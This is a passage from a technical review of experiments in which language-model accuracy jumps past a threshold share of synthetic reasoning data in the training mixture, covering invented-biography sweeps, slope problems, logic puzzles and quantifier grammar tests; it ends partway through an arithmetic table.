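# Sudden accuracy jumps as the share of synthetic reasoning data grows in a training mixture

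## What it means to vary the share of synthetic data

Developers train a language model, which assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, on a mixture of mostly web text and smaller collections of reference works, mathematics, code and other material. Some of the mixture may be synthetic data, meaning text that a program or another model wrote, such as several hundred thousand short reasoning problems with their answers. To study the effect of such problems, researchers train a series of models that differ only in the problems' share of the mixture, then test each model on problems of the same kind. In some experiments accuracy stays at the level of guessing over a range of shares and then climbs steeply, while in others it rises smoothly. Some researchers call the steep climb a phase transition, a term from physics.

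### Next-token training

Before training, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. In base 2, the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4 and about 10 bits for 1/1,000. The loss is the average penalty. It varies continuously, so it can fall even while the model still almost never produces the correct token. For example, raising that token's probability from 1/1,000 to 1/500 lowers the penalty by a full bit.

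A model trains on reasoning problems as it does on any other text, and what it learns from them competes with what it learns from the rest of the mixture. Specialised sources usually make up very little of that mixture. In OLMo 2, a model family with public training data, over 95% of the tokens come from the web and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*).

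### Problems with known answers

Four kinds of reasoning come up repeatedly in this research. One invented problem for each:

- Logic: If Ana has the key, Ben is at home. Ben is not at home. Does Ana have the key? (No.)
- Quantifiers: Five boxes stand on a shelf. Two are red and three are blue. Are all of the boxes red? Are some of them red? Are at most three of them red? (No, yes, yes.)
- Numbers: Mira has 14 coins. Tom has 3 fewer than twice as many. How many does Tom have? (25.)
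- Space: The bakery is north of the school. The school is north of the bridge. Is the bridge north or south of the bakery? (South.)

A program writes the coin problem by drawing two names and the numbers 14, 2 and 3, computing 2 × 14 − 3, and filling the blanks in a fixed sentence. New draws give a new problem, and the program computes its answer too, so no one has to solve it by hand.

More elaborate generators work backward from the question. *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that first picks people, attributes and relationships from word lists (7,944 names, for example) and chooses a query, such as how cold Dave is on a numerical scale. It then writes a rule whose conclusion would answer the query, and adds facts or further rules that satisfy that rule's conditions, until the chain reaches a chosen depth. Running the chain forward yields the answer. The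 program adds irrelevant facts and rules as distractions and turns everything into English with templates, 222 of them for attribute facts alone. Finally, a language model smooths the wording. The researcher controls difficulty directly by setting the depth, the number of conditions per rule and the range of the numbers.

For richer logic, an outside solver determines the answer. One generator in *Reasoning Core* (2025) produces premises such as "no wise person in the room is creative", and an automated theorem prover works out whether a further statement follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither. A later paper on the suite, *Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2026), adds planning programs and computer algebra for other tasks.

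Automatically generated answers can still be wrong. In another paper titled *Reasoning Core*, Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026) audited the older collection Reasoning Gym and confirmed material defects in 13 of its 105 tasks. One scorer gave full credit to any non-blank answer. A fault like that could easily create or hide a sudden change in accuracy, so researchers should check the generator before interpreting the accuracy curve.

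### The mixture share

The mixture share, r, is the fraction of training tokens that comes from the dataset under study. If the whole run has S tokens, the dataset supplies rS of them and everything else supplies (1 − r)S. In a run of one billion tokens with a 1% share, the synthetic part is 10 million tokens, or 500,000 problems at 20 tokens each. Most of those 20 tokens are template, so if the answer is one token long, the 10 million tokens contain only 500,000 places where solving the problem helps the prediction.

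Not all papers plot the same quantity. Lacombe and colleagues use r for the ratio of synthetic to natural tokens, so r = 0.5 is a synthetic share of one third and r = 1 is a share of one half. Spiegelhalter, Franke and Hutter (2025), in *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities*, report a "replay" percentage, where 100% replay means web text only, so at 5% replay, task data makes up 95% of the mixture.

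The dataset whose share is varied can also contain much more than examples of the task. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues hid problems of the form "find the largest of these 30 numbers" in a large corpus of mathematical web pages, and r was the whole corpus's share of the training mixture. The problems made up less than 0.02% of the corpus, so at r = 0.5 fewer than one training token in 10,000 belonged to the task. Reading r as the task's share of the mixture would overstate that share by a factor of thousands.

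### What a share sweep holds fixed

A share sweep is a set of training runs meant to differ only in r, the share of synthetic data. The runs also differ in a second way, because raising r requires either less of the other data or a longer run.

Most of the relevant sweeps keep the total number of tokens fixed, so adding synthetic text removes natural text. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models to say which of two countries is larger, on mixtures of 1.1 billion tokens with synthetic shares of 0, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The lost natural text hardly matters here, since it amounts to only 11 million tokens even at 1%. It does matter at the upper end of a wide sweep. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) covers ten shares from 0 to 100%, where the synthetic data is text written by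 language models rather than template problems, and the mixture at 100% contains no natural text. For web text that a model had rephrased, the loss on held-out text was lowest at a share of about 30%. A curve with a best point in the middle reflects both the benefit of adding synthetic text and the harm of removing natural text, and varying the share alone cannot separate the two effects.

The alternative is to keep the natural text fixed and add synthetic text to it. Lacombe and colleagues did this with 0.5 billion natural tokens, adding up to another 0.5 billion synthetic tokens. The run with the most synthetic text is therefore twice as long as the run with none, so any gain reflects both a different mixture and more training. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) call this the additive setting in *Procedural Pretraining*. In their substitutive setting, they cut the natural text and look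 for the small amount of synthetic text that makes up for the loss. They also place all the synthetic text before the natural text, so a given synthetic share describes a different kind of training than it would in a shuffled mixture.

Neither design separates the effect of the synthetic share from the effect of the number of synthetic tokens. Ten million synthetic tokens are 1% of a one-billion-token run and 0.1% of a ten-billion-token run. If accuracy first rises above chance at 1% in the one-billion-token run, the cause could be the share or the number of tokens, and researchers can only distinguish the two by running a second sweep with a different training length. The threshold share, at which accuracy first rises above chance, is therefore specific to a model size, dataset and training length.

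The model's starting point also matters. A model that starts from random parameters has seen no problems before, so a synthetic share of zero means no practice beyond what the natural text contains. In continued training, the researcher trains a finished model further on the new mixture. Spiegelhalter and colleagues began with a 1.7-billion-parameter model that already scored 54.9% on bAbI, a set of 20 simple question types that includes counting, negation and relative position, so their curves could not have begun at chance. A smooth rise in continued training is weak evidence against a threshold, because the model may have crossed it before the experiment began.

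The synthetic part can consist of fresh or repeated examples, and Gu and colleagues used both. For problems about the slope of a line through two points, a program drew new coordinates each time, so a larger share meant more distinct problems. For invented biographies, whose facts a model can only memorise, the dataset was finite, so a larger share meant more repeats. With 320,000 biographies, a share of 10% and 32 billion training tokens, each biography appeared about 100 times.

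A single sweep can pass from one regime to the other. The corpus that Chan and colleagues used mentions 215 countries and territories, which form about 23,000 pairs. At 20 tokens a sentence, a 0.01% share of 1.1 billion tokens is about 5,500 comparisons, too few to show each pair once. A 1% share is about 550,000, enough to show each pair more than twenty times on average, though the generator favoured countries that natural text mentions often. The model could have memorised the comparisons at the higher share, so the researchers also ran a test with 20% of the pairs held out of training.

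The value of repeating data depends on the data and on what the repetition is compared with. With equal token budgets, Spiegelhalter and colleagues got clearly better bAbI scores from unique problems than from many passes over 1,000 problems per type. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that repeated mathematics could largely replace new mathematics, while more than two passes over Wikipedia text substantially worsened the loss. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) compares repeated training with a single pass over the same data, which shows what the extra passes add, and separately with training on fresh data at equal compute, which shows how much is lost by repeating data instead of using new data.

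### Accuracy and chance level

Most of the steep curves plot accuracy. Exact-match accuracy counts an answer as right only if every token is right, so steady progress on single tokens can look like a late jump in accuracy on whole answers. For example, if a model gets each token of a four-token answer right half the time, independently, it scores about 6%. At 90% per token, it scores about 66%.

Chance level is the accuracy a model would get by guessing. It is 50% for a choice between two countries, a third where there are three possible labels, and 0.44% in the biography experiments, where the model has to name a birth date, city, university, major and employer. A model whose accuracy stays at chance may still have learned something. Sileo and colleagues found exact-match scores near zero in their smaller models and multiple-choice scores that mostly moved by one or two points, so they relied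 on the loss, which still showed small shifts in probability.

### Four axes

Sharp curves appear in plots with four different horizontal axes: data share, model size, training time and problem difficulty. These axes compare different things. In a plot of data share, each point is a separate model trained on its own mixture, whereas a plot of model size compares models of different sizes trained on the same mixture. Chan and colleagues also examined OLMo-2 models trained on natural text alone, and found that those with 13 and 32 billion parameters learned to compare countries by area while those with 1 and 7 billion never did. A plot of training time follows a single model. The 32-billion-parameter model began to solve the comparison after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model only after about a trillion. If its developers had stopped training the 13-billion-parameter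 model at half a trillion tokens, it would have looked too small for the task.

Difficulty differs from the other variables because changing it doesn't change the training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Logical Phase Transitions*, tested 16 finished models on logic problems of increasing complexity. To score a problem's complexity, they add 1 for each "and" or "or", 2 for each quantifier or negation, 3 for each conditional, 3.5 for each exclusive "or" and 2 for each reasoning step, then take the square root of the sum. A problem with four "and"s, two quantifiers, one negation, three conditionals and four steps has a sum of 4 + 4 + 2 + 9 + 8 = 27 and a score of about 5.2. They report that accuracy holds steady over a range of scores and then collapses towards one-third, the level expected from guessing, and they compare this to water freezing.

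Their results are less dramatic than the comparison. They sort the problems into nine bins of rising complexity. The largest drop between adjacent bins is in Qwen3-14B, which falls from 70% to 46% between the sixth and seventh. Qwen2.5-7B declines fairly steadily, from 95% to 85%, 75%, 60%, 54% and 37%, and then stays close to chance. Fine-tuning and step-by-step prompting raised accuracy but left the region of steepest decline about where it was. Even a sudden drop along this axis would show only where a trained model fails, not how that model would have done with twice as much logic in its training data.

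### Jumps and kinks

In physics, a phase transition is a change in the state of a material when an outside condition such as temperature crosses a particular value. Boiling water is a jump, because its density drops abruptly to that of steam. Iron, which becomes magnetic when it cools below its Curie temperature, shows a kink instead. Its magnetisation grows continuously from zero, and only the slope of the curve changes suddenly.

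An accuracy curve could have a jump, a kink, or merely a steep rise. A jump would mean that two almost identical mixtures produce very different models. With a kink, accuracy just past the threshold would still be close to chance. Telling these shapes apart requires training runs at closely spaced shares, and the runs take a lot of compute. Chan and colleagues' three non-zero shares are a factor of ten apart, so when the model fails at 0.01% and learns at 0.1%, the threshold could be anywhere in between and accuracy could rise along a curve of almost any shape.

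## Experiments in which accuracy rises only above a threshold share

The clearest evidence for a threshold share comes from experiments that Gu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025. Most of the experiments measure how many invented facts a model memorises, and two use problems that the model has to work out. Memorisation is less like reasoning, but the results are easier to interpret because a model can't deduce invented facts.

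### Invented people in web text

A program generated many fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. It drew every value at random from a fixed list, independently of the others, so a person's name and university don't help predict the birth city.

Each biography has one sentence for each of five attributes, and each sentence has five possible templates. Each time a biography appears in training, the program picks the templates again and shuffles the sentences. This allows 5⁵ × 5! = 375,000 versions of each biography, so a model gains little by memorising one passage word for word and has to connect the name with each attribute's value.

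Gu and colleagues made several such datasets, describing between 10,000 and 1.28 million people each, and mixed them into FineWeb-Edu, more than a trillion tokens of educational web text. On these mixtures they trained models with the design of Pythia, a public family of language models, at sizes from 14 million (14M) to 6.9 billion (6.9B) parameters. Most started from random parameters. The biographies amount to less than a billion tokens, so a typical run repeats them many times without getting through all the web text once.

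The researchers give the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and have it generate as many tokens as the correct answer has, choosing the most probable token at each step. They measure exact-match accuracy, averaged over people, attributes and templates.

Guessing gives 0.44% on this test. A model could score about that much by giving every person the same university and employer from the program's lists. A score near 0.4% is therefore consistent with a model that has learned what the biographies look like but nothing about any particular person. Above that level, accuracy roughly equals the share of facts the model has stored, so the scoring rule alone is unlikely to turn steady progress into a sudden rise.

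### Accuracy at eight shares

The most finely spaced sweep uses a 70M model and 320,000 biographies containing 1.6 million facts. Every run lasted 32 billion tokens. The accuracies below are averages over runs that started from different random seeds. The middle column gives the number of times each biography appeared in training (exposures), calculated from the figure of about 100 at a share of 0.1.

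| Share of biographies (r) | Exposures per biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 100 | 0.4% |
| 0.15 | about 150 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | about 200 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | about 250 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | about 300 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | about 350 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | about 400 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | about 450 | 58.1% |

Raising the share from 0.1 to 0.2 has no visible effect, but raising it to 0.4 takes accuracy from chance to 40%. The chance-level accuracy at 0.2 is more surprising than the jump, because at that share the training data already includes every biography some 200 times, in varied wording.

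Accuracy first rises above chance at a share of 0.25, but only by about 0.4 points, or roughly 6,000 of the 1.6 million facts. From 0.3 onwards it climbs by 13 to 20 points for each further 0.05. A straight line through the last four points reaches zero at a share of about 0.27, so the threshold share is between 0.25 and 0.3. The rise is spread over most of the remaining range and continues at 0.45, so of the two shapes from physics, it looks more like a kink than a jump.

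Accuracy rose more abruptly in the 410M model. Gu and colleagues trained it for the same 32 billion tokens on a mixture with 1.28 million biographies, at shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Accuracy stayed near zero up to 0.3 and was about 80% at 0.4. Averaged over that last interval, the rise was more than twice as steep as the 70M model's. It could have happened within a much narrower range, since there were no runs between 0.3 and 0.4.

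The two curves can't show how the threshold share depends on model size, because the dataset changed too. The larger model, nearly six times the size of the smaller one, needed at least as high a share. But it also had four times as many people to learn, and at any given share each biography appeared a quarter as often, about 75 times at 0.3 and 100 times at 0.4.

### A matching threshold in model size

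Gu and colleagues ran that comparison with the 320,000 biographies. They trained models from 14M to 410M parameters at fixed shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, again for 32 billion tokens. At each share, accuracy was near zero for the smaller models and rose quickly to more than 60% past a certain model size. That size was smaller at higher shares.

At a share of 0.1, larger models learned most of the facts from the same mixture that the 70M model failed on, with the same number of exposures. The 70M model's failure therefore can't be explained by 100 exposures in varied wording being too few for any model to learn a fact. The small models also had more than enough training by the Chinchilla scaling law, the usual rule for using computing power efficiently. Their 32 billion tokens were about four times what the rule recommends for a 410M model, and the multiple is several times larger for a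 70M model.

Allen-Zhu and Li, who introduced the biography design, had earlier found no such threshold. When they trained models on invented biographies alone, the amount of stored knowledge grew in proportion to model size. The web text must somehow cause the flat stretch in the mixed runs. Gu and colleagues attribute it to the model's limited capacity, which goes to whichever part of the mixture lowers the loss most.

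They also repeated the share sweep in models of 2.8B and 6.9B parameters, and again found that accuracy stayed flat before rising. The shares were far lower in these runs, at no more than about 5% for the 2.8B model and 4% for the 6.9B model. These are closer to the shares developers use for specialised data, since few would devote a third of a training run to one narrow source.

However, these runs differ from the others in almost every respect. They continued the training of existing Pythia models for only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens, with 20,000 and 10,000 biographies. If a biography is about 100 tokens long, as the exposure figures above imply, a share of 1% would show each one about ten times in either model, which may be too few. Lack of capacity seems an unlikely cause, since a 70M model can store more than half the facts in 320,000 biographies and the 6.9B model had only 10,000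 to learn. The replications therefore confirm that larger models can produce a curve of the same shape, but the cause may well be different, and the short training run is the most obvious explanation.

### Separating the share from the number of exposures

A single sweep can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number of exposures, so Gu and colleagues also trained the 70M model at shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for 64, 32 and 16 billion tokens respectively. Each run included 12.8 billion tokens of biographies, or about 400 exposures per person. Accuracy still depended on the share. It stayed near zero at 0.2, even though that run was the longest, while at 0.4 the model learned a large part of the facts. Much longer runs at 0.2 did not raise accuracy either.

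This is some of the paper's best evidence because it shows that the proportion itself matters. The same 400 exposures have a different effect with four times as much web text between them than with one and a half times as much.

The same set of runs varied three training settings:

- Batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update of its parameters: 256, 512 or 1,024.
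- Peak learning rate, which controls how large those updates are: 0.00025, 0.001 or 0.004.
- Learning-rate schedule: either a gradual decline over the run, or a long constant stretch with a decline at the end.

The general pattern was the same at all the learning rates and batch sizes tested. Learning was slower at the lowest learning rate. Smaller batches did slightly better at shares of 0.4 and 0.8, probably because they allow more updates for the same amount of text.

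The batch-size result also shows that the relevant frequency is how often a biography appears per token of training text, rather than how much biography text each update contains. A batch of 1,024 sequences at a share of 0.2 contains as much biography text as a batch of 512 at a share of 0.4, but the two runs had different results.

However, all of these checks used shares well away from the threshold. They make it unlikely that the failure at 0.2 or the success at 0.4 is due to the particular choice of settings, but they don't show whether a different learning rate would move the threshold from, say, 0.27 to 0.33.

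### Calculating a slope

Memorising a birth city is different from solving a problem, so Gu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a task that requires applying a rule, calculating the slope of the line through two points. For (3, 10) and (7, 22), a model has to subtract 10 from 22 and 3 from 7, then divide 12 by 4 to get 3.

The researchers started from OpenWebMath, a large collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with generated slope problems. This gave them control over nearly all the slope practice in the maths corpus. For each problem, the generator draws four whole numbers from 0 to 99 as coordinates, with different x values for the two points, and fills in a random question template and a step-by-step answer template. The researchers then mixed the modified corpus with FineWeb-Edu, trained Pythia models from random parameters,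 and tested each on 1,000 newly generated questions, grading only the final answer.

In a sweep of shares up to 0.4, the 70M model's accuracy again stayed low at small shares and rose rapidly at larger ones. With the share fixed at 0.1 or 0.2, accuracy rose in the same way as model size increased from 14M to 410M.

Memorisation alone can't explain the models' accuracy. The generator can produce 100 × 99 × 100 × 100 = 99 million different questions, and a model was trained on about 3.5 million examples. Even if it memorised all of them, it could answer at most 3.5% of the test questions from memory, or about 35 of the 1,000. Its accuracy was far above that, so it must have learned something that carries over to new pairs of points.

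How much the model learned is less certain. The slope depends only on the two differences, which have 199 × 198 = 39,402 possible pairs. Across 3.5 million examples, each pair appears about 90 times on average. A model could therefore do well by learning to subtract and then recalling a memorised quotient, without learning a general method of division. This would be easier if the worked answers write out the subtractions first. The experiment rules out memorising whole questions, but it doesn't rule out this combination of subtraction and memorised quotients.

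### Finding the largest of 30 numbers

Gu and colleagues report that a model reached 60% accuracy at finding the largest of 30 numbers after seeing fewer than 3,500 examples. It could not have done this by memorising whole questions. If each number can take 100 values, there are 100³⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible lists, so the chance that a new test list matches one of those examples is effectively zero.

A model could reach 60% accuracy without comparing all 30 numbers, because the largest is usually very high. Suppose the generator draws every number uniformly from 0 to 99, which fits the size of the input space. Then 99 appears in about 26% of lists, so a model that always answered 99 would be right that often. A model that checked only for 99, then 98, then 97 would be right on 60% of lists. This rule still works on new problems, and learning it from so few examples is notable, but it is much simpler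 than comparing 30 numbers. Breaking down accuracy by the correct answer would distinguish the two, since a model that compares the numbers should also succeed on lists whose largest number is 90.

For both the slope and largest-number problems, r is the share of the whole modified maths corpus, and the task's own share is far smaller. If each slope example were 100 tokens long, 3.5 million examples would make up about 1% of a 32-billion-token run. Comparing these curves with the biography curve therefore does not show that reasoning and memorising have similar threshold shares.

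The design also makes it harder to tell what causes the rise. Increasing the share of the maths corpus gives a model more slope problems, but also more arithmetic, more worked solutions and more text in which numbers appear in order. Any of these could help it subtract coordinates or recognise that 98 is larger than 64. The largest-number task probably depends heavily on this indirect help, because it has fewer than 3,500 direct examples. So the threshold might be in the general number skills that the corpus teaches, and a model might manage the specific task once it has learned them. A sweep that varied only the number of slope problems and kept the rest of the maths corpus fixed would settle this.

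The biographies don't have this ambiguity, since training on one invented person's biography gives a model no information about another person. They are therefore better evidence that a threshold exists than the reasoning tasks, which are evidence that it isn't confined to stored facts.

### Limits and later work

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that computing costs limited them to few random seeds, and that real datasets are more mixed than theirs. The second limit probably matters more. Every biography in a run appears equally often and is about equally hard to learn, so all of them become learnable at nearly the same share. In a real encyclopedia, some facts appear thousands of times across the web and others once. If each fact had its own threshold, a model would learn the common facts at a much smaller share than the rare ones, and its average accuracy over the encyclopedia could rise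 smoothly.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, build their theory on this kind of uneven data. They assume that the skills within each source range from very common to very rare, and that a model learns the common ones first. As a source gets more weight, the model gradually learns its rarer skills, so the loss on that source also changes gradually. Like Gu and colleagues, they assume that a model has limited capacity. Both papers can therefore be right, and a sharp threshold would occur when everything in a source is equally common.

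As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a rerun of the biography sweep, though later papers use its ideas or similar data. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) uses the idea that a model divides its capacity among sources to predict loss from model size and mixture, but it does not test the accuracy curve. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes an experiment with 15,000 invented people whose facts appear both as biographies and as question-and-answer pairs. The model learned the question-and-answer form almost perfectly, at the expense of the biographies. Here too, one part of the mixture crowded out another, but the experiment compares formats, so it gives no threshold share.

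In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted entirely new tasks at controlled frequencies into Dolma, a public training corpus, and trained OLMo models from 4M to 4B parameters on the modified corpus. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. This is the closest independent parallel to the result that a lower share of biographies requires a larger model, and the experiments used different models, web text and tasks.

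Huang and colleagues also built a miniature version with 32 simple prediction tasks, some common and some rare. Small networks could learn any one task alone, but in the mixture they learned the common tasks and did badly on the rare ones. Training for up to ten times as long made no difference. In one variant, the researchers withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time, then presented its examples in a concentrated burst, keeping the task's overall frequency unchanged. A narrow network learned some of the task in each burst but forgot it before the next, while a wide network retained more and built on it. The 70M model may be forgetting in the same way at a share of 0.2, which would explain how 200 exposures can have no visible effect on its accuracy.

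Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, reports a threshold for a different ability. When a sequence of random tokens occurs twice in a text, a model can learn to look back at the first occurrence and copy what came next. Dong, an independent researcher, took models with the Pythia architecture that did not yet have this ability and continued training them on plain text mixed with passages of repeated tokens. The ability formed in all 10 runs above a certain concentration of such passages and in none of the 12 runs below it. According to Dong, training at low concentrations undoes the partly built mechanism faster than the passages build it up.

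The runs are small and few, but they use separate seeds, which can reveal differences between runs that an average can hide. Dong found that at a critical concentration, the ability formed in four of five runs. If single runs near a threshold either succeed or fail in this way, a curve averaged over seeds will rise gradually even though no model has half of the ability. For the 70M model at a share of 0.3, an average of 7.3% could come from several runs that had each learned a few facts, or from one run whose accuracy had jumped while the others were still at chance.

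## How the curves differ between logic, quantifiers, numbers and space

No published study appears to have varied the share of synthetic data for logic, quantifiers, numbers and space under a single design. The evidence comes from separate studies with different models, training methods and tests. Several compare just one amount of synthetic data with none, which can show whether the data helped but not where a threshold lies.

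The training method also affects the curves. In next-token training, a model learns a little from every token of a worked answer, even if it could never have produced that answer itself. Some of these studies instead use reinforcement learning, in which an existing model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. The model learns almost nothing from problems it never solves, so accuracy can stay at zero no matter how many such problems researchers add.

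### Logic

In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) assembled 35 kinds of automatically checkable logic puzzle, including Sudoku, ciphers and puzzles about who is lying. They used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, on the puzzles. After training on about 16,000 puzzles, the 7B model's accuracy on new puzzles of the same kinds rose from 2.8% to 44.4%. After training on about 33,000 harder puzzles, the 32B model's accuracy rose from 1.6% to 52.9%.

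Some of that gain probably comes from learning how to answer at all. Training on the puzzles raised the 7B model's score on KOR-Bench, an outside reasoning test, from 11.6% to 48.1%, but the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model already scored 38.6%. Puzzle training therefore gave about 10 points more than ordinary instruction tuning.

The same team also trained the 7B model on a mix of 17,000 puzzles and 17,000 maths problems, and compared it with a model trained on maths alone. The mixed model's KOR-Bench score rose steadily during training and ended nearly 10 points higher, with about the same maths accuracy. For the 32B model, they added 17,000 puzzles to 44,000 maths and coding problems, so puzzles made up 28% of the mixture. This raised accuracy on BBEH, a hard collection of reasoning tasks, from 18.5% to 28.6%, and on KOR-Bench from 58.6% to 65.0%.

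These steady gains were measured over training time at one fixed share of synthetic data, so they don't show what would have happened at a share of 5% or 10%. The same limit applies to the logic-and-number problems from the LogiNumSynth generator. Liu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on them and gained 10.2 points on FOLIO, an outside test of formal deduction, but a single before-and-after comparison can't show the shape of a curve.

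SynLogic found one sharp contrast between model sizes. The 7B model stayed at zero accuracy on eight of the 35 tasks, even after the researchers made them easier, while the 32B model improved across the full set. Reinforcement learning can produce such a split from a modest difference in ability. The models made 16 attempts at each puzzle. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, about 98% of puzzles yield no correct answer to reinforce, whereas if one in 20 succeeds, more than half yield at least one. Adding more puzzles of the same difficulty would therefore do little to improve the weaker model.

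Logic also involves several skills. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, trained a 107M model on stories in which people exchange objects. Deductive problems require following the events forward to work out, say, who ends up with the ball, while abductive problems require working backward to recover a missing event. The researchers compared 15 sets of reinforcement-learning problems that covered different levels of difficulty. Each set had 220,000 problems, including 140,000 deductive and 60,000 abductive ones.

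When a training set left out some difficulty levels, deduction at those levels still improved at least half as much as at the levels the set covered. Abduction became worse than it was before reinforcement learning. A curve for "logic" would therefore depend on how much of the benchmark tests abduction, and on whether the extra data adds new difficulty levels or more examples at the same levels.

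*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing deduction across a range of reasoning-data shares. Its problems follow a chain of relationships between people, such as "the neighbour of Ana's teacher". The training data mixes single facts with worked chains, and some facts never appear in a chain. Each test chain needs at least one of those facts, so the model has to use a fact it has only seen on its own.

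Mixtures beat both pure facts and pure chains in every version they show. Four-step chains did best with a larger share of single facts than two- or three-step chains. For a much simplified model, the researchers also derived the best weight to put on single facts. It is approximately

1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L(1 − q),

In the formula, L is the number of steps in a chain and q is the fraction of facts left out of the chains. With 30% of the facts left out, going from two steps to four raises the best weight from 0.54 to 0.60. The formula always gives a value between one third and two thirds, and that value changes smoothly. But it only describes where a mixture works best, so a task could still show a threshold at low shares even if its optimum moves smoothly.

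### Quantifiers

The best dose-by-dose evidence on quantifiers concerns grammar. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained GPT-2 Small (124M parameters) for 20 passes over 100 million tokens of web text. They tested it on BLiMP, a set of 67 grammar tests made of sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

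The model scored below 50% on nine of the tests. For each of the nine, the researchers trained a new model after replacing 1% of the web text with documents that a larger language model had written to include the tested construction. That 1% contained only about 3,000 relevant sentences. Eight of the nine scores improved.

One of the nine tests concerns the scope of "only". The word "ever" is acceptable in "Only the guests whom Mary invited have ever complained", but not in "The guests whom only Mary invited have ever complained". Accuracy on such pairs rose from 20.9% to 69.4%. The researchers also tried smaller doses, and the table gives the results for both quantifier tests and, for comparison, two tests on reflexive pronouns.

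| Grammatical sentence (ungrammatical version) | No synthetic text | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the guests whom Mary invited have ever complained (The guests whom only Mary invited…) | 20.9% | 41.9% | 31.0% | 69.4% |
| Each guest was there waiting (There was each guest waiting) | 23.4% | 13.2% | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| It's herself that Mary admired (It's herself that admired Mary) | 37.2% | 72.3% | 71.3% | 78.9% |
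| The sisters who met Tom praised themselves (…praised himself) | 49.0% | 46.1% | 49.6% | 46.0% |

The score for "only" doubles at the smallest dose, then falls, then more than doubles. The targeted sentences probably did not cause the early rise. Accuracy on "only" ranged from 26% to 45% in the eight models that received 1% of text aimed at some other construction, and was 17% in a control model with 1% of untargeted synthetic text. The scores at both smaller doses fall within that spread, and only the score at the 1% dose is above it. If there is a threshold, it most likely lies between 0.1% and 1%, or roughly 300 to 3,000 sentences.

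Accuracy on the sentences with "each" follows a similar course but ends at 51.8%, about chance. By contrast, about 30 sentences were enough to raise accuracy on the "It's herself that Mary admired" test from 37% to 72%, while models given other targeted text scored between 28% and 51% on it. No amount of text improved accuracy on the "The sisters who met Tom praised themselves" test.

On these tests, accuracy can start well below chance. A model that scores 20.9% isn't guessing at random, since it prefers the wrong sentence about four times out of five. It could be favouring sentences in which "only" and "ever" are close together. If so, more data would first weaken that preference, and the score could rise by about 30 points before the model did better than chance.

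What the model learned about "only" may also be narrow. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that BLiMP's tests of this type all use the word "ever", so they measure knowledge of where that word can go. The synthetic sentences also followed the same pattern as the test sentences. A model can pass the test without working out whom an "only" sentence is true of.

The main evidence on quantifiers in actual reasoning comes from *Unravelling the Logic* (Madusanka, Valentino and colleagues, 2025). In its problems, a model has to say whether a set of statements can all be true together. For example, "at most 10 nurses are singers", "at most 15 people who aren't nurses are singers" and "at least 40 bakers are singers" can't all be true, because the first two allow at most 25 singers.

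The researchers fine-tuned several models on 130,000 such problems. About half of them are consistent, so guessing scores about 50%. Flan-T5, an open model family, reached 58% with 220M parameters, 72% with 770M and 89% with 3B. Gemma-2b reached 84%. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, all from 2023 or earlier, scored between 49% and 54% when asked the question without examples. With twenty worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reached only 57%.

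Some of what the models learned from fine-tuning was superficial. The training problems used numbers from 10 to 50. Flan-T5's 3B model still scored 85% with numbers from 100 to 500 and 83% with numbers from 1,000 to 5,000, but 79% when the numbers ranged from 100 to 5,000. Madusanka and colleagues suspect that the models compare first digits, which works when all the numbers have the same length but fails for 900 and 2,000.

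The study used only one training set size, so it gives no curve over the amount of data. Its term "phase-change region" refers to the ratio of statements to nouns at which about half of randomly generated problems are consistent, not to a change in accuracy as data grows. Problems in this region tend to be the hardest for solving programs, so the researchers drew their data from it.

### Numbers

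Arithmetic has the most complete range of tested mixtures. Huang, Zhang and colleagues also trained a 150M model for 10 billion tokens on mixtures of FineMath, a corpus of mathematical web pages, and MathLake, a collection of maths problems with worked solutions. They varied MathLake's share from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points and measured the loss on the solutions to GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. MathLake has only 277 million tokens, so a higher share also meant more repetition. The middle column gives the number of passes through MathLake, calculated from these figures.

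| Share of worked problems | Passes over them | Loss on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.785 |
| 10% | 4 | 1.613 |
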